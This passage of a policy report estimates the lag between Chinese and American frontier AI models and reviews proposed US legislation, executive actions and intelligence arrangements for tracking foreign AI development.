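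DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before V4. By V4's release in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 1,260 points. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

The statistical error in this calculation is small. If the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, it gained almost 60 points a month, so V4's margin of error of 28 points amounts to about two weeks. The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, so the gap appeared to be two months rather than eight.

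The lag can differ just as much between subjects. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, but in hacking it matched one from February 2026, a lag of four. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so there was no lag on that test, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). But GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench, also reported by Zhipu, was a little below what CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Comparing scores from two testers is risky, since even CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 21% in one July report and 24% in another.

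Some analysts express the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These percentages are hard to use because an average depends on the mix of easy and hard tests. GLM-5.2, for example, trailed GPT-5.5 by 4 points in graduate-level science and by 19 on ExploitBench. The average gap also shrinks as the leading models approach 100%, even if the weaker ones are no closer on harder work.

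### Current estimates, and what they compare

Many published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They would diverge if a Chinese company kept a better model closed, or if an American company released a very good open-weight model.

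| Estimate | Comparison | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | Hacking | About 4 months |
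| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and best public closed models | General | About 3 months |

Epoch AI's October estimate appears in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model by those scores was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. CAISI does not seem to have assessed Kimi K3.1 Pro, since the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of updates is GLM-5.3.

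The table's rows use different tests and count different models, so they can't establish whether China is catching up, though it may be. To measure a trend, Congress would need one tester to apply the same method repeatedly.

All of these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, and laboratories use their best models internally before announcing them. If both countries' developers held models back for the same time, the lag would not change. Otherwise:

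True lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If the measured lag between American and Chinese releases is six months, but American developers finish their models three months before release and Chinese developers one month before, the true lag is eight months. Nobody outside the companies knows these two delays well, and they probably vary from model to model. The delay matters most when AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can benefit from a model it never sells.

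### When a small lag reflects copying

A Chinese developer can match a six-month-old American model by finding similar methods itself or by distillation, and the measured lag is six months either way.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, citing GLM-5.1, a Zhipu model that critics accuse of being distilled from Opus 4.6 and that beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks. If the accusation is true, a distilled model can outperform the original, perhaps because the developer adds its own training.

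Some of CAISI's results fit the White House's view better. DeepSeek V4 was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on the private PortBench. But a developer that trained on the public test questions would produce the same pattern without copying anyone's model.

Distillation may also affect some skills more than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits. American companies try to block requests for exploits, so a developer distilling their models would have fewer good examples to copy. If so, Kimi K3's exploit score would reflect Moonshot's independent ability more closely than its other scores do. Zhipu reported a much higher exploit score for GLM-5.3 a month later, so any such barrier did not stop every Chinese developer for long.

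Some copying happens by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek said that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. American developers also train on the web, so "independent ability" has no clear definition for any developer's models.

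A crackdown on distillation could provide better evidence, because a developer that depended on American outputs should fall further behind without them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. However, the United States has tightened its rules on rented chips at the same time, so if the lag grows in 2027, either or both policies could be the cause.

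American developers' records could help show whether a Chinese model's gains came from distillation. A company that detects a distillation campaign can count the answers the accounts collected on each subject. CAISI could then check whether the Chinese model had improved most in those subjects. CAISI is already tasked with making voluntary agreements with American developers, so it could ask for these records but could not require them.

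## Bills to make CAISI a centre for tracking frontier AI

CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a Commerce Secretary could close it or tell it to stop testing Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, members of the House put forward three bills and a longer draft on how the government should watch frontier AI. One bill, H.R. 9363, would require a yearly comparison of American and Chinese models.

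### Why a centre that watches China has to test American models

Most clauses in these proposals concern American developers, but they are also relevant to tracking China. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so a tester who knows only the release dates of American models can underestimate how far China is behind.

American models also give early warning of what Chinese models will be able to do. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the skill. If that gap holds, what an American model can do in December is a fair guide to what models that anyone can download will be able to do by the following summer. Hospitals and power companies could use those months to fix their software. The forecast would be wrong if a Chinese laboratory found a better method first, so the centre would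 still have to test Chinese models.

The government may already have made one bad decision because it lacked such a comparison. In June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to private threat reports. According to CyberScoop, those reports described abilities that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models already had. If so, the controls denied customers abilities they could get elsewhere. Officials with current test results for both countries' models could have checked this before imposing the controls.

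### A small centre with a yearly report

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. The bill would write CAISI into law as part of NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would require CAISI's director to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", a legal term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director could also add any other relevant system, which would matter if a Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore.

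CAISI would also have to compare the two sides' systems on key "capabilities milestones" chosen by its director. Milestones, such as completing a month-long software project, may work better than average scores, because the lag on each one is the time between the dates when the two sides reached it. However, a director could pick milestones that favour American models, so CAISI ought to publish the list before it runs the tests.

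Each year, within 90 days of the President's budget request, the Secretary of Commerce would send a report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The report would compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems and describe new abilities that could affect national security, including ones the director expects in the coming years. Readers could later use that forecast to check CAISI's judgment, which they could not do with the model assessments in the China AI Power Report Act.

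This short clause would give Congress much of what it needs to know about capability, but it would send the report to the wrong people, leaving out the intelligence committees and the committees that write chip export laws. It also doesn't provide for a classified annex. Congress could fix each problem with one sentence.

CAISI's link to the intelligence agencies would be loose. Its director would have to consult them, and would work with the Director of National Intelligence to define which AI systems matter to national or economic security. CAISI could also send its findings directly to the National Security Council. But the duty to consult would bind only CAISI. For example, if the National Security Agency obtained an unreleased Chinese model, the bill would not require it to let CAISI test a copy.

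American companies would give CAISI access only through voluntary agreements. In return, CAISI could not publish what a company told it without the company's consent, outsiders could not obtain the information under freedom-of-information law, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The bill gives CAISI no power to make or enforce rules.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

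Earlier in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This discussion draft would give CAISI 27 duties, several of which would help with tracking. CAISI would evaluate foreign models, study how fast other countries adopt AI, and compare their security practices with American ones. Its yearly report to Congress would also cover investment in infrastructure, so Congress would learn something about resources as well as capability. Other duties, such as listing priority occupations for job training and studying how AI could help combat fraud, have little to do with tracking.

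The draft defines "foreign adversary" but carelessly assigns CAISI duties towards any "foreign competitor", a term it does not define there. A French or Canadian developer could count as a competitor, so a director short of staff might spend time on models that pose no threat.

The bipartisan draft would require companies to disclose much more than H.R. 9363 would. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and auditors licensed by CAISI would check their work. The industry group NetChoice told ArcaMax that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. A safety group in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers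 of advanced AI.

In July the two sponsors introduced the rules for companies as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for them. Every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours. Large developers would normally also send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who broke such an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

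The quarterly summaries would be valuable for tracking because they would give the Under Secretary some information about unreleased models. They would cover risks rather than test scores or completion dates, so the Under Secretary might still not know how far the American frontier had moved. But if the Under Secretary read that an unreleased model could run a cyberattack without human help, they would learn a good deal about what Chinese models may do next.

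The FRONTIER Act does little with this information. It does not require the Under Secretary to assess foreign models, it creates no link to the intelligence agencies, and its yearly report to Congress would cover only anonymised safety incidents. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI. One Commerce office would therefore have the most information about American models while another tested the Chinese ones, and the law would not require them to share their findings.

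The Act's wording could cover a Chinese company too, because it applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has passed the compute threshold. The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at 20% utilisation. A Chinese company that offered Americans a model trained with that much compute would have to publish a risk report with it. But a company with no American offices or assets could ignore the fines, and the Under Secretary could not check its report.

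### Asking how much AI helped to build a model

The fourth proposal, H.R. 10180, addresses the automation of AI research, the development that could change the race fastest. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, they argue that the government has no reliable way to track how fast AI is taking over AI research inside companies. They present the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace that process.

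When a developer lets NIST test a frontier model before release, the two sign a memorandum of understanding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would bar NIST's director from signing one unless the memorandum met two conditions.

First, the developer must agree to disclose, on request, how much AI helped research or develop the model. NIST could ask for any figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of the work the AI did without human review, and the method used to make that estimate. Second, NIST must test whether the new model can do AI research. The disclosure shows what earlier models contributed, and the test indicates what the new one could contribute. NIST would use both to assess trends.

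The usefulness of the answers depends on what NIST asks for. Companies like to quote the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a poor measure of progress. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, and the rest of the work takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose coding used to take 40% of a company's research time. If AI does all the coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. If AI does 90% of all the research work ten times as fast, the project goes more than five times as fast. AI could write every line of code in both cases, so the share of code it writes would not reveal the difference. NIST should therefore ask how long a typical experiment takes from idea to result, and how that has changed.

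The bill would restrict NIST but not developers, so a company that dislikes the disclosure clause could refuse to sign, and NIST would then lose both the test and the information. This is a real danger because the companies where AI does most of the research have the most valuable secrets to protect. The ban applies only to new memoranda, so existing ones would continue on their old terms. It also covers only models that a company submits before release. A company could use a powerful model for its own research for a year without submitting it, and NIST would learn of the model only from what the company disclosed about a later one.

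Chinese developers are unlikely to sign such an agreement, but results from American companies could still help CAISI assess them. If American companies reported that models with a certain score on research tests had doubled the speed of their work, a Chinese model with the same score could probably do something similar for its developer. The speedup might be smaller if the Chinese developer had too few chips to run the extra experiments. CAISI could make this inference by testing a downloaded model, without a source inside the laboratory.

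H.R. 9363 already includes part of the idea, because the House Science Committee accepted Whitesides's amendment directing CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research. H.R. 10180 would add the disclosure clause. Without it, CAISI would have to rely on its own tests and whatever companies chose to publish.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | H.R. 10180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
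| Main task | Test models and report on trends | 27 duties, from testing to licensing auditors | Regulate developers of the largest models | Track how much AI research AI does |
| Foreign models | Test them and compare them with American ones every year | The same, plus foreign adoption and investment | No duty to assess them | No specific duty |
| Intelligence agencies | CAISI must consult them | CAISI must consult them | No role | No role |
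| Information from companies | Voluntary | Compulsory publications, audits and incident reports | Compulsory, including summaries about internal models | On request, under voluntary agreements |
| Money | $20 million a year | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | Registration fees only | None |
| Duration | 5 years | 3 years for CAISI | No end date | No end date |
| Status | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Sent to two committees, July 2026 | Introduced, August 2026 |

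None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. A mid-November copy of AIP's tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only the referral to two committees. Like the China AI Power Report Act, all three bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats will then take over the majority, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The sponsors could still reintroduce the bills, because each has backers in both parties. The Senate may also produce a rival bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill.

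### What the executive branch can do without a new law

The government already gets early access to some American models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies develop a classified test of hacking skill and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access to the model before trusted partners receive it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

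The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make vetting compulsory but could use CAISI to arrange it voluntarily. The difference between voluntary and compulsory vetting may be small in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). After the export controls on Anthropic's models, a company has good reason to think that refusing vetting would harm it.

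The order still leaves large gaps in tracking. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for three months, 30 days of early access still leaves the government without access for about the first two. The test that triggers the process covers hacking, so a model unusually good at AI research but ordinary at hacking could fall below the threshold. Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in August, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to release it, which makes it hard for Congress to know what the government has learned. The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that".

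### Should Congress make companies disclose?

Two Senate bills go further than any of the House proposals for CAISI. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, led by Senator Mitt Romney, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing the most powerful models, developers would have had to convince the office that they had safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

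Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle nuclear secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join it and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

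Compelling companies to cooperate is especially useful for tracking the frontier, because the frontier depends on the single best model and a voluntary system can fail if one company refuses. One refusal would matter much less in a survey of average practice. If four of five leading developers cooperate but the fifth has the best model, the government will misjudge the frontier, and every estimate of China's lag that relies on that judgement will also be wrong.

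Voluntary agreements have advantages too. Engineers are more likely to explain an odd result to a tester who cannot punish their employer. CAISI can also begin at once, while the Under Secretary would need months to write rules under the FRONTIER Act. Companies' concerns about trade secrets are also reasonable. An office that held the weights of every unreleased American model would be a prime target for Chinese spies, and a theft could close the gap between American and Chinese models.

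Congress could avoid most of that danger by requiring companies to report only a few facts. Each large developer could tell CAISI, in confidence, when it finished training its best model, how the model scored on a short list of CAISI's tests, and how much it had sped up the company's research. The weights would stay with the company, and deeper testing could remain voluntary. A company could still cheat on tests it ran itself, so CAISI would need the right to watch some of them or repeat them on the company's machines.

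Outside auditors could do some of this checking, but ensuring their independence is a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, but each very large developer would still hire its own auditor.

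### Money, staff and the right home for CAISI

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations act. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported more money but did not want the dispute to hold up the bill. Other proposals were for $59 million and $84 million.

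The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would have to cover all 27 duties and the supervision of auditors, so tracking might get only a small part of it. A centre with $20 million and a narrow task could learn more about Chinese models than one with $100 million and many duties.

The limit on expert staff may matter as much as the budget. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay specialists up to the Vice President's salary, a little under $300,000, but it could appoint only 15 of them. Together they would cost less than $4.5 million a year, under a quarter of the authorised money. Obernolte proposed removing this limit too, and again withdrew the amendment. Leading AI companies pay far more, so CAISI will probably keep losing people. The LessWrong essay on the FRONTIER Act describes it as under-resourced and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training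 AI from human feedback. The new Under Secretary's office would start worse off, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger budget than CAISI, about £66 million a year (nearly $90 million), and a large technical staff. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, and that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. These estimates are close to what Congress would need for China. The institute got access to models through voluntary agreements, which suggests that CAISI could do much better with more money even without new powers.

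It is less clear whether CAISI belongs in NIST, a standards body. NIST has a long record of careful measurement, and H.R. 9363 would put CAISI's publications through NIST's internal review, which should make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to make the results look more favourable. Companies also talk more freely to an agency that does not regulate them. But NIST usually works openly, while some tests of AI models' hacking and biological skills have to stay secret. The Energy Department has more experience with classified work, but less with public comparisons that outside researchers can check.

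H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move CAISI out of NIST, so its drafters seem unsure where CAISI belongs. A move would take time, and CAISI would probably lose staff. It would be quicker to keep CAISI in NIST and give it more employees with security clearances and a legal right to test any foreign model that the intelligence agencies obtain.

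## A joint intelligence mission on Chinese AI

CAISI can test only those Chinese models that it can download or use online. To learn about unreleased models, the government depends on secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages and reports from human sources. The agencies that gather this intelligence each normally see only part of it, so several proposals would have them work together.

### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

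The White House adopted the idea in July 2025 in its plan for AI policy, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the plan, the intelligence agencies were to work with the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security.

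The plan covers the subject in one sentence, which sets no deadline. It names a lead agency for many other tasks, but not for this one. The sentence is the last item in a list about getting Americans to adopt AI, just after an instruction to keep comparing how widely American and rival security services use AI tools. Neither item mentions a report to Congress.

The government has apparently published no account of how it carried out the instruction. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models rely on its own tests, so they reveal nothing about secret collection. The government's statements on distillation are more informative. Feith notes in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that in April 2026 the White House said it had information that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. American companies could have supplied that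 number from their own records. But three agencies may well have used secret sources when they judged in September that Beijing was probably aware of such campaigns. The government therefore probably has some intelligence on Chinese developers, though outsiders can't tell how much.

### One organisation for Chinese technology

Fist and colleagues set out the most detailed public plan for a joint mission in an August 2026 Institute for Progress report that also recommended tracking foreign compute. They want the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI to collect more intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and chip companies. The agencies would also target laboratories' computer systems and the companies that maintain them.

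The three agencies would set up one organisation for Chinese technology, whose staff would share a location, leadership and computer systems. Its analysts, and those in the military and satellite-imagery agencies, could read all the original intercepts and source reports on these targets rather than another agency's summaries.

Access to raw intelligence could matter a lot for monitoring AI. Suppose the NSA intercepts an engineer's complaint about a training run at an unnamed site, a CIA source hears the site's code name, and a satellite photographs new cooling towers in Gansu. Analysts in three different agencies might each file a minor report, whereas one analyst who saw all the material might realise that a developer had started a large secret training run. But agencies normally restrict such wide access because one disloyal or careless analyst could expose many sources at once.

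The agencies would hire AI specialists from private companies on contract to help interpret what they collect. The NSA would tell CAISI how much AI helps with the NSA's codebreaking, so that CAISI could judge how much a Chinese model with similar test scores might help Chinese codebreakers.

Fist and colleagues propose that the White House order most of this in a classified memorandum. That would be quick, since Congress would not have to pass legislation. But most members of Congress might never see the memorandum, and a later president could cancel it.

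### Which signs would count as a warning?

The new organisation's main product would be indications and warning. In this kind of intelligence work, analysts define observable signs of a dangerous development in advance and then watch for them. Fist and colleagues want warnings of imminent danger from Chinese AI, evasion of chip controls, and breaches of commitments on managing AI risks. They don't list the signs analysts should watch for.

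Analysts would have to start with a precise description of the danger, such as "a Chinese laboratory has a model that does most of its AI research". They could then draw up a list like this one, which is only an illustration:

| Sign | Why it could be a warning | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers stop publishing | They have made a discovery that the company or the state wants to hide | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Whether they have moved to a military or guarded site |
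| A large new cluster has no known customers | A secret training run | A cloud company is building ahead of demand | How its power use varies over time |
| A developer releases far fewer models | It is keeping its best models for the state or its own research | Too few chips, or a failed training run | Chip orders and engineers' messages |
| A developer moves chips from customers to experiments | AI agents are doing much of its research | It has lost customers, or rents chips for them elsewhere | How many experiments AI designed |

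A halt in publication can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. A halt is a weaker sign in AI. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, but that American companies now disclose much less about their methods. Competition can explain much of that change.

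Power use could help detect the second sign. Fist and colleagues explain that a large training run makes many chips work in step, which causes large, coordinated peaks in demand. Serving customers tends to use less power, and more evenly. American agencies would first have to obtain the electricity data, however, and an operator could disguise one activity as the other at some cost.

The last sign is the most direct evidence of automated research, but also the hardest to see. Fist and colleagues want American companies to publish how their research staff and use of AI are changing, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people. The same figures would be excellent intelligence targets in China.

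A simple calculation shows how much one sign should change an analyst's mind:

Odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the danger is real ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has such a model, or odds of 1 to 19. They think there is an 80% chance that its researchers would stop publishing if it had the model, and a 20% chance if it didn't. If the researchers stop publishing, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 46%.

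The signs of a breakthrough may not be independent, however. If Beijing tightened its secrecy rules, laboratories might publish fewer papers and release fewer models without having made one. Analysts who counted these as two separate signs would be much too alarmed.

The mission should agree in advance what officials will do at each level of probability. A 17% chance, for example, would justify ordering more satellite images but not rewriting export law. A false alarm could do harm if it led American developers to skip safety tests to stay ahead.

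### What the 2027 intelligence bills would change

Neither chamber's intelligence bill for 2027 seems to create a joint mission on Chinese AI, though both have provisions that could support one. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved its version on 20 July. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence bill as part of the defence act and may do the same with this one.

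The best model for an AI warning centre is the Taiwan task force proposed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's intelligence chief would have 60 days to set it up. The task force would agree on signs that China was preparing to attack Taiwan, decide what agencies should collect on each sign, and give them shared access to the results. It could have up to 25 staff and would close after five years. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, it would report to the intelligence and defence committees on its progress and on what each agency was contributing.

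Congress could copy most of this for AI, but it would have to add CAISI and the Energy Department, which have no guaranteed seats on the Taiwan task force. Warning would also be harder. Satellites can count the ships and troops that have to gather before an invasion, but a laboratory can train a much better model without any visible change to its building. And while an invasion is a clear event, AI models become dangerous gradually, so the task force would have to decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

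Section 606 would create the counterintelligence office at Commerce. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping foreign spies, but this office would also bring the department relevant intelligence and help its experts, including those without security clearances, share their knowledge with intelligence agencies. For example, an engineer at CAISI could use the office to explain what an intercepted training log means. The Director of National Intelligence would have until January 2028 to seek to establish the office, a slow deadline for AI.

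Under section 501, the NSA could evaluate intelligence related to national security and send the results to Congress as well as the executive branch. A committee could then get the NSA's view of a Chinese laboratory without waiting for a joint assessment. An agency may trust its own intercepts too much, so the committee should also ask for the CIA's view.

Section 603 would write detailed standards for analysis into law. Analysts would have to state how likely a development is and how confident they are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. They would also have to report significant disagreements between agencies and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgment. Agencies already follow similar standards under an internal directive, but a director can rewrite it. Most assessments would need a section explaining how the analysts met the main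 standards. Assessments under 300 words would be exempt, which could easily include urgent warnings.

The chief AI officer in the House bill would lead the agencies' adoption of AI rather than monitor China's. The Biden administration had such an officer, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the post now, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

The House provisions on open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public or commercially available material, may be more useful for tracking. Much of the evidence on Chinese AI is public, including research papers and military tenders. The director would have to tell Congress how much money and how many staff each programme devotes to open-source work. The House put larger reforms of this work in its previous bill, but they were not in the final version.

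One House provision could hinder the mission by cutting off intelligence funding to the Energy Department's national laboratories unless they barred visitors from countries such as China. The ban might keep out spies, but a laboratory that failed to comply could lose the money it needs to help assess Chinese AI.

### More attention to protecting American laboratories

The House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on new threats on 21 July, the day after it approved its bill. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the witnesses mostly discussed how to stop China from spying on American laboratories, not how to find out what Chinese laboratories are doing. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a national security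 adviser in President Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese espionage.

Feith proposed to the same committee a joint counterintelligence mission, led by the intelligence agencies and including the FBI and the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. It would identify private companies whose technology had become important enough for China to steal, and study how China was trying to get it. As an example of the danger, he cited Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets while quietly setting up a company in China. A jury convicted Ding in January.

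A defensive mission could also help with monitoring. If Chinese agents suddenly began approaching engineers who design memory for AI chips, that would suggest Chinese companies were struggling with memory design. Fist and colleagues would put counterintelligence officers in the same organisation as the people who collect intelligence abroad, which would make such a clue easier to use. The clue would not be conclusive, because spies also steal whatever is easiest to get.

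Despite its name, little in the announcement of President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" suggests that it will do this work. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and enforces competition law. The force will consult consumers, public interest and religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

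These are the people to consult about domestic AI policy. Clayton could add Chinese AI to the agenda, since the director already sets priorities for the agencies that collect intelligence abroad. But as far as is publicly known, the force has not been tasked with collecting or assessing intelligence on Chinese laboratories.

### Staff, secrecy and duplication

Like CAISI, a joint mission would struggle to match what private companies pay machine-learning experts. The Senate bill would address this mainly through a fellowship that sends intelligence officers to technology organisations for a year. Five agencies would choose two people each, so only ten would go each year, and some might study subjects other than AI.

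Contractors could fill the gap faster, as Fist and colleagues suggest. But a specialist from an American AI company would read secrets about the company's competitors, and the company might profit if an alarming conclusion led to tighter controls on Chinese rivals. Academics and non-profit researchers would have fewer such conflicts, but Section 604 of the Senate bill would make some of them harder to hire. It bars the director's management budget from supporting analytic work at non-profits that receive money from foreign governments, with some exceptions. For example, a research group with a Japanese government grant could be excluded.

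Secrecy is a bigger problem for Congress, because if the mission reported only to the intelligence committees, most members voting on chip exports would have to take its conclusions on trust. The law should also require the mission to send its warnings to the committees that write export controls, and to publish a summary of each judgment with its level of confidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee already accepts something similar in section 709, under which the assessments that precede AI export licences would be unclassified, with an optional secret annex.

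The mission would also overlap with existing work. The CIA set up separate centres for China and for technology in 2021, and CAISI already tests Chinese models. The overlap would do little harm if the mission concentrated on what CAISI can't see, such as unreleased models, but hiring engineers to repeat CAISI's tests would be wasteful, especially because both would compete for the same few experts.

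To tell Congress how far China is behind the United States, a joint mission would have to assess American AI as well as Chinese AI. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed the Global Technology Leadership Act, which would have created an Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare American and foreign technology using intelligence and commercial data. The bill did not become law. The office would have had to divide its attention between AI and other technologies, but the design was sound. A joint mission could make the same comparison for AI by combining its intelligence on China with CAISI's tests of American models.

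### Would spying make an agreement harder?

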